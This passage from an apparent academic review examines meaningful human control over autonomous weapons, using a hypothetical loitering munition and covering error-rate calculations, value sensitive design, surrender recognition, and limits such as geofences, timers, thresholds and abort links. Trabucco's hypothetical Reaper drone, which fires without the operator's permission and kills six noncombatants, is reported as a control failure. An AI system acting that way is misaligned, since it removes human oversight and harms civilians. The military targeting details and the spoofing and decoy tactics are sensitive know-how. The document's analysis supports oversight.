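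Forty minutes of traffic triples the risk in the small area, so a tight boundary loses much of its value in a long search. Roorda also recommends a smaller area, a shorter time and targets that do not resemble nearby civilian objects, but does not give a formula.

A cap on engagements limits repeated errors, so it helps only with weapons that can attack more than once, such as a drone with six missiles. It helps most when the errors have a common cause, as software errors often do. Suppose the software always mistakes one model of water tanker for a radar vehicle, and six of these tankers arrive in a convoy. Without a cap, the drone could destroy all six, but with a cap of one it would have to stop after the first until a person decided whether it may continue. If the drone's errors are independent, and no real target uses up the one permitted attack first, a cap of one reduces the figure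 for 30 square kilometres only from 0.3 to about 0.26, because two errors in one mission are unlikely.

The other controls fit into the same calculation. Closing the road lowers the number of look-alikes, and a better target profile lowers the chance of misidentification. An operator who noticed and stopped half the errors would halve the result.

Dividing a search into smaller ones does not by itself reduce the total, because six searches of 5 square kilometres give 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 again. The division helps only if the commander uses it, for instance by checking new reconnaissance before each launch and cancelling where civilians have appeared. If intelligence shows which 5 square kilometres contain the air-defence vehicles, the commander can also skip the other five searches. This supports Roff and Moyes, who want a fresh human judgement for each attack.

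The calculation is useful for comparing plans but cannot show that a plan is lawful. It counts only mistaken matches, so it leaves out the risk to a bus beside a real target or to a crew trying to surrender. It also counts a mistaken match the same whether the truck is empty or carrying thirty people. HCSS (2025) warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and displace the judgement the law requires. No formula can settle whether preventing an air raid tomorrow justifies a one-in-twenty risk to a truck driver today. The inputs are also uncertain, since an error rate measured at 0.5% on a test range may be far higher in dust, in snow or against an enemy who uses decoys.

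### Judgements over the life of a weapon

Developers influence the error rate in such a calculation, intelligence staff estimate the traffic, and the commander chooses the area. The 2025 series in *International Law Studies* that Just Security summarises treats all of these as judgements that people embed in a weapon during its life.

Developers exercise control by choosing training data, software and the way a screen presents information. If the training data contain few civilian trucks from the region, the munition may systematically misidentify them, and a commander may not discover this before launch. Lawyers therefore need to be involved while developers make these choices. Commanders add limits on the mission and oversee training, maintenance and updates. They must understand when the weapon is likely to fail, but they do not need to be able to write code, just as they do not need to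 know the physics of a bomb. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop its attacks.

Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco makes a similar case with a hypothetical strike. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone requests permission to fire, but with one second left and the operator still deliberating, it fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. Asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas and the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour. Presumably, one of them allowed the drone to fire without a reply, which even a better operator could not have corrected in fifteen seconds.

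The life-cycle view helps identify such decisions, but it can make control look more complete than it is. Trabucco explicitly does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful human control. Several people can each make a sensible judgement without any of them knowing how the judgements combine. For example, a commander may launch in winter without knowing that the tester measured the error rate in summer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses this by requiring at least one responsible person who understands the system.

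### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting these judgements in a single document, an advance control directive, which states what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene. The directive is meant for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems so slow that people stop paying attention, and groups of systems too large for anyone to oversee in real time.

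A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down the simulation of a fast system until people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that its rare decisions came close together. Devitt's list of contents includes:

- the system's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain and weather it can handle
- the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules that apply
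- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged system
- the records it must keep for later review

For the munition, the directive might allow a launch only if the reconnaissance is less than ten minutes old, and state whether the munition stops searching if it loses its link. Devitt also suggests that senior commanders should understand the directive for each system under them and accept ultimate responsibility for its use, which would partly satisfy the tracing condition.

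The model comes from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Devitt admits that the directives have a poor record. They have helped in some situations, for example with dementia patients, but much evidence indicates that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few planning conversations cover what eventually happens.

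Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that a machine will not depart from what people authorised. The first point is an advantage. The second is less reassuring, because a doctor who sees that a directive no longer fits the situation can at least raise the question, whereas a munition will carry out the outdated instruction exactly. Devitt's less controversial examples, such as robots sent to find trapped miners, also carry less risk of unintended harm than a search for targets. The directive is probably most valuable as a way to make a commander write down and sign assumptions, though it does not ensure that they remain true.

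### When earlier judgements go stale

Every form of control in this section shares that weakness. A commander assesses the valley from the last reconnaissance report, and conditions there may change before the munition strikes. Civilians may return to their homes or flee along the valley road, perhaps because of the fighting. The air raid that justified the attack may also have been cancelled. Boulanin and colleagues consider it fundamental to an attack's lawfulness that the user's assumptions remain valid.

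Defenders of planning reply that tight limits leave too little time and space for anything important to change. Planners can check this roughly by calculating how far a vehicle could travel. A bus moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 27 kilometres during a forty-minute search. If the reconnaissance is already twenty minutes old at launch, a bus that was 40 kilometres away when the aircraft took its pictures could reach the valley before the search ends. The commander would therefore need to know what is on the roads for 40 kilometres around, or close them. With live pictures at launch and a ten-minute search, the distance falls to less than 7 kilometres.

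The reply works when the targets are military by nature, no civilians are present and the users can keep them out. Boulanin and colleagues give naval vessels and incoming missiles as examples of targets whose status is unlikely to change while the weapon operates. The same is true of the vehicles the munition targets, so a short search of a closed, empty valley could rely on judgements made before launch.

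Mission planning fails for targets that are military only because of how someone is using them, such as a bridge or a borrowed truck, since no planner can predict when that use will end. It also fails in towns, where civilians are close enough to walk into the danger area during even a ten-minute search. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users in such places cannot foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone and also need real-time supervision. They think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments.

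Surrender is a harder problem because the crew of an air-defence vehicle are in the valley from the start. A shorter search makes it less likely that the crew will be surrendering when the munition attacks, but the munition still cannot recognise a surrender. Commanders can reduce the risk by attacking vehicles that are unlikely to have people in or near them, though few planners will have information that precise.

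An enemy can also deliberately make the plan's assumptions fail by moving a radar beside a school or jamming the link to the operator. Because the link can be jammed, a commander cannot rely on supervision to make an unsafe plan safe. When the link drops, the munition may continue only if the attack would be lawful without an operator. Otherwise it has to stop, and this requires software that enforces the rule.

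## From values to design requirements

Value sensitive design is a method for turning moral aims into features that engineers can build and check. Engineers can cut a munition's link to test whether it stops as required, but it is much less obvious how to test a moral aim such as sparing people who surrender. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed the method for computer systems from the early 1990s, and researchers began proposing it for autonomous weapons around 2017.

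The method assumes that technology is not neutral. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in a primer on using it for autonomous weapons, illustrates this with gun safeties. On an M16 rifle, the soldier has to move a lever off the safe position before firing. On a Glock pistol, pulling the trigger all the way also releases the safety. The designers of both guns valued safety, and both designs prevent accidental shots, but they differ in whom they protect, because the Glock's removes a short delay that might have saved the person it is pointed at.

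### Three investigations

Friedman and colleagues define a value loosely as something "a person or group of people consider important in life". Designers then carry out three kinds of investigation and go back and forth between them.

In the conceptual investigation, designers work out which values are at stake, whose they are, and what to do when they conflict. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. For the invented loitering munition, the commander and launch crew are direct stakeholders. Civilians in the valley and the crews of the air-defence vehicles are indirect stakeholders, whom designers tend to overlook.

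The empirical investigation uses interviews, focus groups, surveys and observation to study what stakeholders understand and care about. The technical investigation examines how particular features, especially thresholds, support or hinder the values. For example, the video-call program Zoom offered artificial backgrounds, which let people hide homes that might reveal their income. But the software needed a certain contrast between face and background, and it sometimes hid darker-skinned users altogether. Setting the munition's match threshold involves a similar choice, because accepting looser matches means missing fewer radar vehicles but hitting more trucks.

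### The values hierarchy

Designers can record their reasoning in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms (rules of conduct that serve the values) in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. A reader can go down the hierarchy to see how the team means to achieve a value, or up to see why a feature is there.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello (2021) develops two hierarchies for autonomous weapons. Both begin with distinction as a value the weapon should promote. Umbrello then adds values the weapon should respect, taken from a European Union expert group on AI, and norms taken from the AI for Social Good principles.

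| Value to respect | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Make claims about the system that tests could disprove, and deploy it in small steps | Model validation, adversarial testing, live monitoring for changes in the data |
| Explicability | Explain the system in terms its particular user can follow | Tools that explain predictions, a dictionary of variables and datasets |
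| Respect for human autonomy | Let users intervene in a way that suits them | Manual override, both on site and remotely |

The last column is not yet specific enough for an engineer. "Adversarial testing" is an activity, and a weapon cannot fail it until somebody sets a pass mark. A usable requirement might be that the munition misidentifies no more than one civilian truck in a thousand as a radar vehicle, in dust and at night, against an opponent who uses decoys. The hierarchy gives the reason to test for this, but not the figure of one in a thousand.

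Umbrello also applies the method throughout the weapon's life, because software that learns can acquire behaviour its designers cannot see and lose values they built in. He proposes trials that start very small and grow, as drug trials do. William Roper, who had run acquisition for the US Air Force, took the opposite view in a 2021 interview: "It's better to let the AI start doing and learning". Umbrello replies that such destructive systems require more prudence, and that nobody needs them urgently enough to justify skipping trials.

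### What researchers have asked people

Little empirical work exists. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians about a scenario in which a fast car carrying weapons and driven by a known insurgent approached from behind a mountain range. The values that emerged as important were blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety.

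Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that several of these are not values. The scenario was also a problem because it could remind soldiers who had served abroad of real danger, while most Dutch civilians would find it remote. Differences between the two groups may therefore partly reflect the scenario. Verdiesen and Dignum later ran structured discussions with two groups, using more realistic scenarios, but the participants had professional or expert knowledge. Neither study sampled civilians who might one day live where such a weapon is used.

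In 2023 Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published account of anyone taking an autonomous system through all three investigations. Secrecy is one likely reason, since a team cannot show outsiders a classified sensor. Schedules are another, because whoever did the first conceptual round may have changed jobs before the second. The debate is also so polarised that officers and campaigners may not want to meet. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical weapons or meeting each group separately.

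Verdiesen's (2024) thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the Royal Netherlands Army supported, did go through all three stages. However, its technical stage modelled how people plan and evaluate drone flights, not the weapon itself.

### Verdiesen's oversight framework

Verdiesen thinks "control" is the wrong word to rely on. Engineers and soldiers use it to mean the ability to directly cause or prevent an outcome, and in Verdiesen's view nobody has that ability once an autonomous weapon is in flight. This goes too far for weapons with an abort command, but it is true of any munition that has lost its communications link. Verdiesen therefore adds human oversight, which includes the institutions around the weapon and aims to ensure that someone has to explain what happened.

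Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises the framework as three layers across three periods. The layers are the technology, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern them. The periods are before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine resulting blocks contains a component of control. For the munition, these components might include the search boundary that engineers set before launch, the operator's monitoring during the flight, and an official inquiry afterwards.

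Verdiesen's running example is an armed drone that protects soldiers while they clear roadside bombs. It recognises faces, weapons and explosives, is programmed with several ways to engage a threat, and must keep out of a restricted zone. In the scenario, the drone detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers.

The framework turns accountability into things an outsider can observe before and after the flight. For the restricted zone, an evaluator can compare the approved route with the flown one without knowing the software. The approach works badly for the movement behind the rock, because an evaluator cannot tell from any flight record whether the drone was right to treat a person as a threat. An inquiry may still find out who set the firing options and improve them for the next mission, which is useful but does not help anyone the drone has already wrongly killed.

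### The two-tier argument

Verdiesen adds oversight because control over the weapon seems insufficient. Umbrello is more optimistic. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (2021), he argues from four premises that two kinds of control can together be enough, even for a weapon that nobody supervises after launch.

1. Military operations already limit what any soldier or weapon can do. Umbrello relies on Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who adds little to decisions that others made before take-off. Most of the control therefore belongs to the armed force as an organisation.
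2. Planning is not sufficient, because a weapon may behave differently from what its planners expect. Design has to supply the rest by meeting the tracking and tracing conditions: the weapon responds to the relevant moral reasons, and its behaviour leads back to someone who understands both the weapon and their own responsibility.
3. Each level needs the other. Planners can choose a weapon sensibly only if they know what it can do, and designers can make it respond to the planners' reasons only if they know what those are. Planners should therefore sit on the design team.
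4. A weapon that is under control at both levels is under meaningful human control, whoever or no one is watching it.

Umbrello concludes that "full" autonomy is not in itself the problem, and that more autonomy may increase control. The paper recommends that a ban target particular types of weapon instead of autonomy, but it does not call for building fully autonomous weapons.

Under this argument, if a weapon kills no more civilians than the estimate its planners approved, responsibility traces back to the planners. If it exceeds that estimate, against its instructions, investigators ask whether the designers made it responsive to the planners' intentions. If the designers did not, the weapon was never under meaningful control and nobody should have used it. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not help anyone find the fault before the attack.

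The fourth premise is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by control. The first is easier to challenge because the munition's planners, unlike the pilot's, have not examined the actual target. Umbrello accepts that changing engagements are difficult but associates the difficulty mainly with ground weapons. The munition flies and still has to find its own targets, so the distinction between air and ground does not separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

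The less planners know about a target, the more the argument depends on its second premise. Critics should concentrate on that premise, specifically on whether engineers can make a weapon respond to the right moral reasons when it encounters a target that nobody has examined.

### Four properties a designer can work towards

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put in a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a mostly Delft-based group that included van den Hoven, tried to make them more concrete in *Meaningful human control*. They propose four properties and illustrate them with an automated car. The car can normally complete a trip by itself, and its maker advertises this. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must stay alert and take over when a light and a loud sound signal them to. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention.

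**A morally specified operating domain.** Car makers already define the roads, weather and traffic in which a driving system can work. The group wants them to add where it ought to work, considering reasons such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it. Engineers can enforce the physical limits with tools such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area. The moral limits will stay blurred, so people have to decide borderline cases. The munition's domain might be "valleys without civilians". Software can keep the munition inside a valley, but somebody has to establish that no civilians are there.

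**Compatible representations.** The people and the machine need compatible pictures of the situation. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's software has handed control to the driver, nobody is steering. Designers also have to decide whether the car should represent only a pedestrian's position and movement, or also their age and intentions. Designers of a munition similarly have to decide whether its software should represent people near a target or only vehicles.

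**Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to do, and have authority only over what they are able to do. A driver with full legal authority over the car has little ability to prevent a crash if the alarm sounds only a second before it. Likewise, a munition operator may have an abort button but no time to use it.

**Explicit links to responsible people.** Whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, investigators should be able to trace any action of the system to the decisions behind it, so those decisions must be recorded. In the car example, the vehicle recognises an accident, pulls over and reminds the driver of the duty to help. This requirement is stricter than the original tracing condition, which did not require the link to be easy to inspect.

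The group considers all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, at least to some degree, but having them all may not be enough. The group does not say how much of each is required. The properties came from brainstorming across several disciplines, so they are a well-argued proposal that still needs testing on real systems.

### How the 2025 principles compare

Calvert addresses similar topics using a different method, drawing principles from published work on defence, automated driving and healthcare. Calvert's main addition is the distinction between people close to the machine, such as its operator, and more distant ones, such as designers, regulators and society.

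| Design question | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Calvert |
|---|---|---|
| Where may the system operate? | In an explicit domain with technical and moral limits | No separate principle |
| How do people and machine share control? | Responsibility must not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability | Clear roles for each, including when a person intervenes |
| Who answers for the result? | People whose decisions the records link to it | At least one capable person, close or distant |
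| How does control improve over time? | People and machine update their pictures of each other | Distant people change the design or training; user and machine learn from experience |
| What if something fails? | A fallback state, as one possible technique | Redundancy, as a principle of its own |
| Who takes part in design? | Stakeholders help define the domain | Broad involvement in design and later evaluation |

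Redundancy is a sensible addition, and Calvert notes that theories of meaningful human control had left it out. Learning from experience transfers less well to weapons. A driver who gets to know a car's weaknesses will probably supervise it better, but a munition that changed its own behaviour in the field would no longer be the weapon that lawyers had reviewed. It seems safer to let the crew learn and have engineers make every software change.

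Calvert also admits that the framework captures tracing much better than tracking. Identifying the chain of people around a machine is fairly easy, but the moral reasons the machine should respond to still have to be defined and validated for each system. Umbrello's argument has the same weak point.

### A crew leaves its vehicle

Surrender is a good test of whether a hierarchy can close this gap. Suppose the munition has found an air-defence vehicle and is circling above it. Three people climb out. One raises both arms, one carries a rifle, and the third runs.

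Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people who are *hors de combat* because they have surrendered, are incapacitated or are "in the power of an adverse Party". They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, stress that the protection applies even if the attacker does not recognise a person's status but should. A poor sensor therefore does not automatically excuse an attack on a protected person.

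The munition targets the vehicle rather than its crew, and an abandoned vehicle may still be a lawful target. But a designer who cares about the value behind Article 41 will still want to avoid killing people who have surrendered beside the vehicle. The hierarchy below turns that aim into design requirements, using invented numbers.

| Level | Content | Can engineers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | People who are out of the fight should not be killed | No, people have to accept it |
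| Legal norm | Do not attack anyone whom Article 41 protects | Not directly |
| Norm for this weapon | Do not strike a vehicle if the blast would kill such people | Only through the requirements below |
| Requirement 1 | Detect at least 99 in 100 people within 50 metres of the vehicle | Yes, in stated light, weather and terrain |
| Requirement 2 | Keep checking until three seconds before impact, and be able to turn away until then | Yes, in flight trials |
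| Requirement 3 | Recognise raised arms and white flags | Partly, for the gestures that testers thought of |
| Requirement 4 | Recognise that a person has given up or can no longer fight | No |

The hierarchy stops yielding testable requirements between the third and fourth levels. To score a test, engineers need a correct answer for each case. They can measure whether somebody was standing within 50 metres. But a crew member who runs may be taking cover, trying to escape or going to fetch another weapon, and two experienced lawyers watching the same film could disagree about which. More training data would not solve this, because the people labelling the data would disagree too.

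Umbrello and Wood complicate this further with an imagined case from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a group of tanks meets Iraqi foot soldiers in open desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no weapon that can damage a tank and no radio to call for help, and the tank crews are reasonably sure of this. The Iraqis have not surrendered, but in Umbrello and Wood's view they are powerless and thus out of the fight, so the tanks may not fire on them. If the tanks have their own infantry alongside, the Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they are back in the fight because they can kill some of that infantry.

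A soldier's status would then depend on what the attacker's forces can do and how vulnerable they are. The crew member with the rifle poses almost no danger to an uncrewed munition overhead, but would be a threat to a friendly patrol 300 metres away. The crew looks the same to the munition whether or not the patrol is there, so a better camera would not reveal the difference. The munition would also need information about where friendly troops are, whether the crew has a radio, and whether another missile launcher is within reach. Umbrello and Wood infer that each type of autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard for when enemy soldiers are out of the fight.

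Umbrello and Wood's reading of the law is open to dispute. Armies may lawfully attack a train carrying soldiers who are far from the front and cannot defend themselves. Umbrello and Wood concede that they have no direct answer to this, but reply that the existing rules are not fully coherent either, since they protect a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. Even a designer who rejects their view cannot test requirement 4, because an intention to surrender is itself hard to recognise.

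Engineers could program the munition not to strike when it detects anyone outside the vehicle. They can test this rule thoroughly, and it protects a person with raised arms without the munition having to interpret the gesture. But it also spares crews who are still fighting, and an enemy could shield every vehicle by posting a guard or a dummy next to it. The rule doesn't protect people who want to surrender but are still inside. An army might reasonably accept these drawbacks, but it should acknowledge that it has replaced the value with something easier to measure. Alternatively, the munition could send the picture to a person, in which case the requirement would concern the communication link and the time available.

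Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot tell lawful from protected targets misunderstand the principle, which governs what combatants do. That is a fair point about the law, and close to Roorda's about crude weapons. It is less help here, because the people in any crewed vehicle might surrender. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes a related objection, that reliability in recognising people who are out of the fight depends on the context and the user, so no single number can describe it. The 99 in 100 figure above would mean little without a statement of who was using the munition and where.

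Umbrello's thesis is stricter on this point than the two-tier argument might suggest. It holds that meaningful control is possible only for certain aerial weapons, and that weapons that cannot determine in context whether soldiers are out of the fight should be prohibited until they can.

### Whose values count?

The vehicle's crew and the civilians in the valley have the most to lose, but researchers cannot invite them to a design workshop, so they have turned to whoever is available. Verdiesen skipped a full stakeholder analysis and worked with four obvious groups: the military, policymakers, industry and non-governmental organisations. Umbrello at one stage proposed including mainly military values, and Boshuijzen-van Burken objected that this was unlikely to persuade the rest of society.

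One reply is that the law can represent those who are absent. Verdiesen observes that countries with very different histories have formally endorsed principles such as the protection of civilians. Boshuijzen-van Burken would add public debate as a source, citing the Martens clause, which protects people through "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience where no specific law does. But public opinion varies between countries. In a study that Umbrello summarises, Wyatt and Galliott examined how policymakers and scholars in the Asia Pacific differ over such ethical questions, including meaningful human control. They called for a more culturally inclusive version of the method.

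The law is a good substitute on questions it has settled, partly because the enemy's government may have signed the same treaties. It does not specify whether the munition should detect 99 people in 100 or 999 in 1,000. Designers could at least interview people who surrendered in earlier wars or lived close to the fighting before choosing a detection rate.

### Who settles conflicts between values?

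Circling for another minute gives the munition a better view of the crew but gives the enemy more time to shoot it down. Engineers call an excess of such conflicts moral overload. Van den Hoven and colleagues think it can prompt innovation, because a better design can sometimes meet both demands. A sharper sensor might identify the crew in ten seconds and remove most of the conflict. When no such improvement is available, someone's interests have to give way, and value sensitive design provides no ranking for deciding whose.

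Jacobs and Huldtgren argue that the method needs an explicit ethical theory. Without one, designers cannot tell a moral value from a preference, and a majority of stakeholders could outvote a minority that suffers severe harm. International humanitarian law partly fills this gap because it forbids commanders from setting aside a surrendered soldier's protection for convenience.

Leaving the ranking to context is riskier. Umbrello suggests that designers of aerial weapons may set distinction aside as a technical priority because planners deal with it in the briefing. That could work when the target is a fixed compound, but for the munition it would drop the requirement where planning is weakest. The hierarchy is still useful then, because it records the choice so that a reviewer can challenge it.

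### Does the method make bad weapons respectable?

Some supporters of value sensitive design have recommended it partly because it could make autonomous weapons more acceptable to the public. Boshuijzen-van Burken, whose research had Australian defence funding, concludes that it can help gain societal support if designers choose stakeholders carefully and inclusively. Opponents of these weapons can reasonably worry that a manufacturer will hold workshops and draw up a hierarchy of values without changing its plans.

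Umbrello replies that designers should have to satisfy both the laws of war and the norms for AI, so that they cannot use a noble purpose to excuse a bad system. Umbrello would also prohibit any weapon that cannot go through gradual trials and lifelong monitoring. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also accept that a system may be unacceptable in some settings. Boshuijzen-van Burken wants ethicists and designers to begin by asking why anyone would want the weapon at all.

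The strength of these answers depends on how likely a project is to actually be stopped. A design team with a contract to deliver a munition is badly placed to conclude that nobody should build it. An army could make its promise to stop more credible by writing down, before work begins, which test results would end the project, and by giving the decision to end it to someone outside the project.

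## Limits built into the machine

An army that promises to cancel a project if test results are bad needs features it can test. Most features that restrict an autonomous weapon are fairly ordinary engineering, such as a clock, a stored map or a radio receiver. These features support three elements of control. Foresight means a commander can predict before launch what the weapon might do, intervention means someone can stop it after launch, and accountability means investigators can work out what happened and who was responsible.

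| Limit | What it depends on | Element of control |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic boundary | A correct position | Foresight |
| Timer or engagement counter | A clear rule for what starts the clock or counts as an attack | Foresight |
| Narrow target profile | Features that civilian objects lack | Foresight |
| Confidence threshold | Scores that stay accurate in the field | Foresight, and intervention if doubtful cases go to a person |
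| Frozen model | Surroundings like those in the tests | Foresight and accountability |
| Abort link | A working connection and enough time | Intervention |
| Self-destruct or self-deactivation | A fuze or battery that behaves as designed | Foresight |
| Log | Memory that survives and that someone can read | Accountability |

A Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was restricted in where it went and what it looked for, but nobody could call it off. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that an operator is believed to have programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software would pick the exact target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software had learned to recognise propane tanks,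 but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. It carried a camera but no antenna to receive commands. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage, though Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered computers showed one of its products.

### Boundaries and false positions

A geographic boundary is a set of coordinates that software repeatedly compares with the weapon's estimated position. The hypothetical loitering munition would start turning back early enough to stay inside the valley. Engineers should apply the boundary to the target as well, because a munition just inside the line can hit a truck just outside it.

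The munition's position usually comes from satellite signals, which are very weak when they reach the receiver. Jamming drowns them out and leaves the receiver with no position, but designers can at least program a response to that. Spoofing is worse because it replaces the real signals with false ones, so the munition might search the next valley while recording that it is in the right one. IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated jamming and spoofing that make drones veer off course or fall out of the sky.

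A munition can also estimate its position from its own acceleration and turns, but the errors accumulate. Suppose the estimate drifts by 2 kilometres an hour and the commander has set a square boundary enclosing 5 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the munition could be a third of a kilometre from its estimated position. To guarantee that it stays inside, it would have to keep that far from every edge, which leaves about half the area. After forty minutes, the possible error is 1.3 kilometres, and no estimated position guarantees that the munition is inside the square. A boundary that depends on such an estimate has to shrink during the flight, or the flight has to be short.

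Some drones compare the ground below with stored pictures instead. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Geran drones do this. The Zaporizhzhia drone also carried terrain images. The technique makes a boundary more dependable under jamming, although snow or heavy shelling can make the pictures outdated. It also lets a drone fly deep into a jammed area where no operator can reach it, so it can improve foresight while removing the operator's ability to intervene.

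### Timers and counters

A timer is probably the hardest limit for an enemy to defeat, because it needs no outside signal. It is more likely to fail because it was poorly specified. Forty minutes from launch and forty minutes from arrival over the valley are different limits, and a clock that restarts when the computer reboots in flight could double the search time. Designers also have to decide what happens to a dive that begins two seconds before the time runs out. The US directive calls for a weapon to finish its engagements within the intended time, so the software should not start an attack it cannot complete in time.

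An engagement counter blocks the firing circuit once the weapon has made its permitted number of attacks. It has to count attempts instead of successes, since a missile that misses its target may still have hit something. A limit shared by a group is harder to enforce, because the weapons must signal each other when one of them has attacked. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals. Drones like that cannot share a limit, so a commander who wants at most two attacks has to launch only two drones.

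### Target profiles and confidence thresholds

Engineers can narrow a target profile by requiring several sensor readings to match it at once. Suppose shape recognition mistakes 1 civilian truck in 100 for an air-defence vehicle, and a radar receiver wrongly attributes a military signal to 1 truck in 20. If the errors are independent, both will occur for only 1 truck in 2,000. But if a real radar is operating beside a line of trucks, the receiver may attribute its signal to all of them, leaving only the shape test to prevent them from being identified as targets. The narrower profile also misses more real targets, such as a vehicle whose crew has switched off its radar.

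A profile can be narrow and still describe the wrong thing. Software that recognises propane tanks perfectly will find them at civilian petrol stations.

Recognition software normally gives each object a score, and a confidence threshold withholds fire below a chosen value. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9 the munition accepts 85% of air-defence vehicles and 0.5% of similar civilian trucks. In a valley with 2 air-defence vehicles and 60 trucks, it would on average produce:

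- true matches: 2 × 0.85 = 1.7
- false matches: 60 × 0.005 = 0.3, as in the earlier calculation

So 15% of the software's matches would be wrong, even though it rejects 99.5% of trucks. If the air-defence vehicles left the valley an hour ago, every match is wrong, whatever the threshold. The commander's intelligence about what is there therefore affects the error rate as much as the software does.

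Software that gives a confidence score of 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times in ten. Developers can adjust the scores to match the error rates in their test data, but the adjustment holds only for similar data, and recognition software can give a high score to an object unlike any in its training data. A threshold works best when the cause of doubt lowers the score, as when a vehicle is blurred or half hidden. The munition could then circle for a better view or, if it has a working link, send the picture to a person.

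### Arkin's ethical governor

Around 2008, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with US Army funding, tried to build a more ambitious limit called the ethical governor. This software checked every proposed use of lethal force and could veto it. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds.

The governor stood between the program that proposed an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It worked in stages:

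1. Other software identified the target and stated how certain it was. Below a threshold set for the mission, the target was not eligible for attack.
2. The governor turned sensor data and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compared these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One violation was enough to stop the attack.
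4. It then checked whether the mission's orders actually required an attack. If they did not, the weapon held its fire.
5. If the attack was both permitted and required, the governor searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm. A table set out how much harm was acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity.

The group tested the prototype in a simulator, using an uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. The attack program proposed a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that would spare both buildings, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

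The demonstrations showed that software can apply a list of prohibitions consistently when its information is correct. Arkin's group openly assumed that accurate identification would become possible, which is the main reason the governor did not solve the problem. If the munition's recognition software labels a bus as a radar vehicle, the governor receives the same label and does not detect the error. The governor is more useful for protecting places such as hospitals, which planners can mark on a map beforehand, but it then works much like a boundary and needs a correct position.

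The table for incidental harm is also hard to defend as an account of proportionality. Its values were hypothetical, and choosing real ones would take human judgement that no formula can replace. The program treats a target that has surrendered as a non-combatant, but this rule works only if other software has recognised the surrender. Boulanin and colleagues add that a weapon programmed to hold fire at the sight of a white flag, however well it recognises surrender, still takes away a person's discretion to show restraint when the law does not demand it.

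The governor would also have sent military lawyers a message to review after the action, which supports accountability. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks, but he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the system. He told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback". In an interview with Robohub, Arkin described a later version for health care, the intervening ethical governor.

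### When jamming removes the abort command

The abort link is the limit best suited to unforeseen events, such as a bus stopping beside the target. An operator sends a coded command, and the munition checks that it is genuine and breaks off the attack. The most important design choice is what the munition does when it receives no signal. Designers can make it stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, so that jamming ends the attack. If they instead make it carry on until it receives an order to abort, jamming prevents anyone from stopping the attack.

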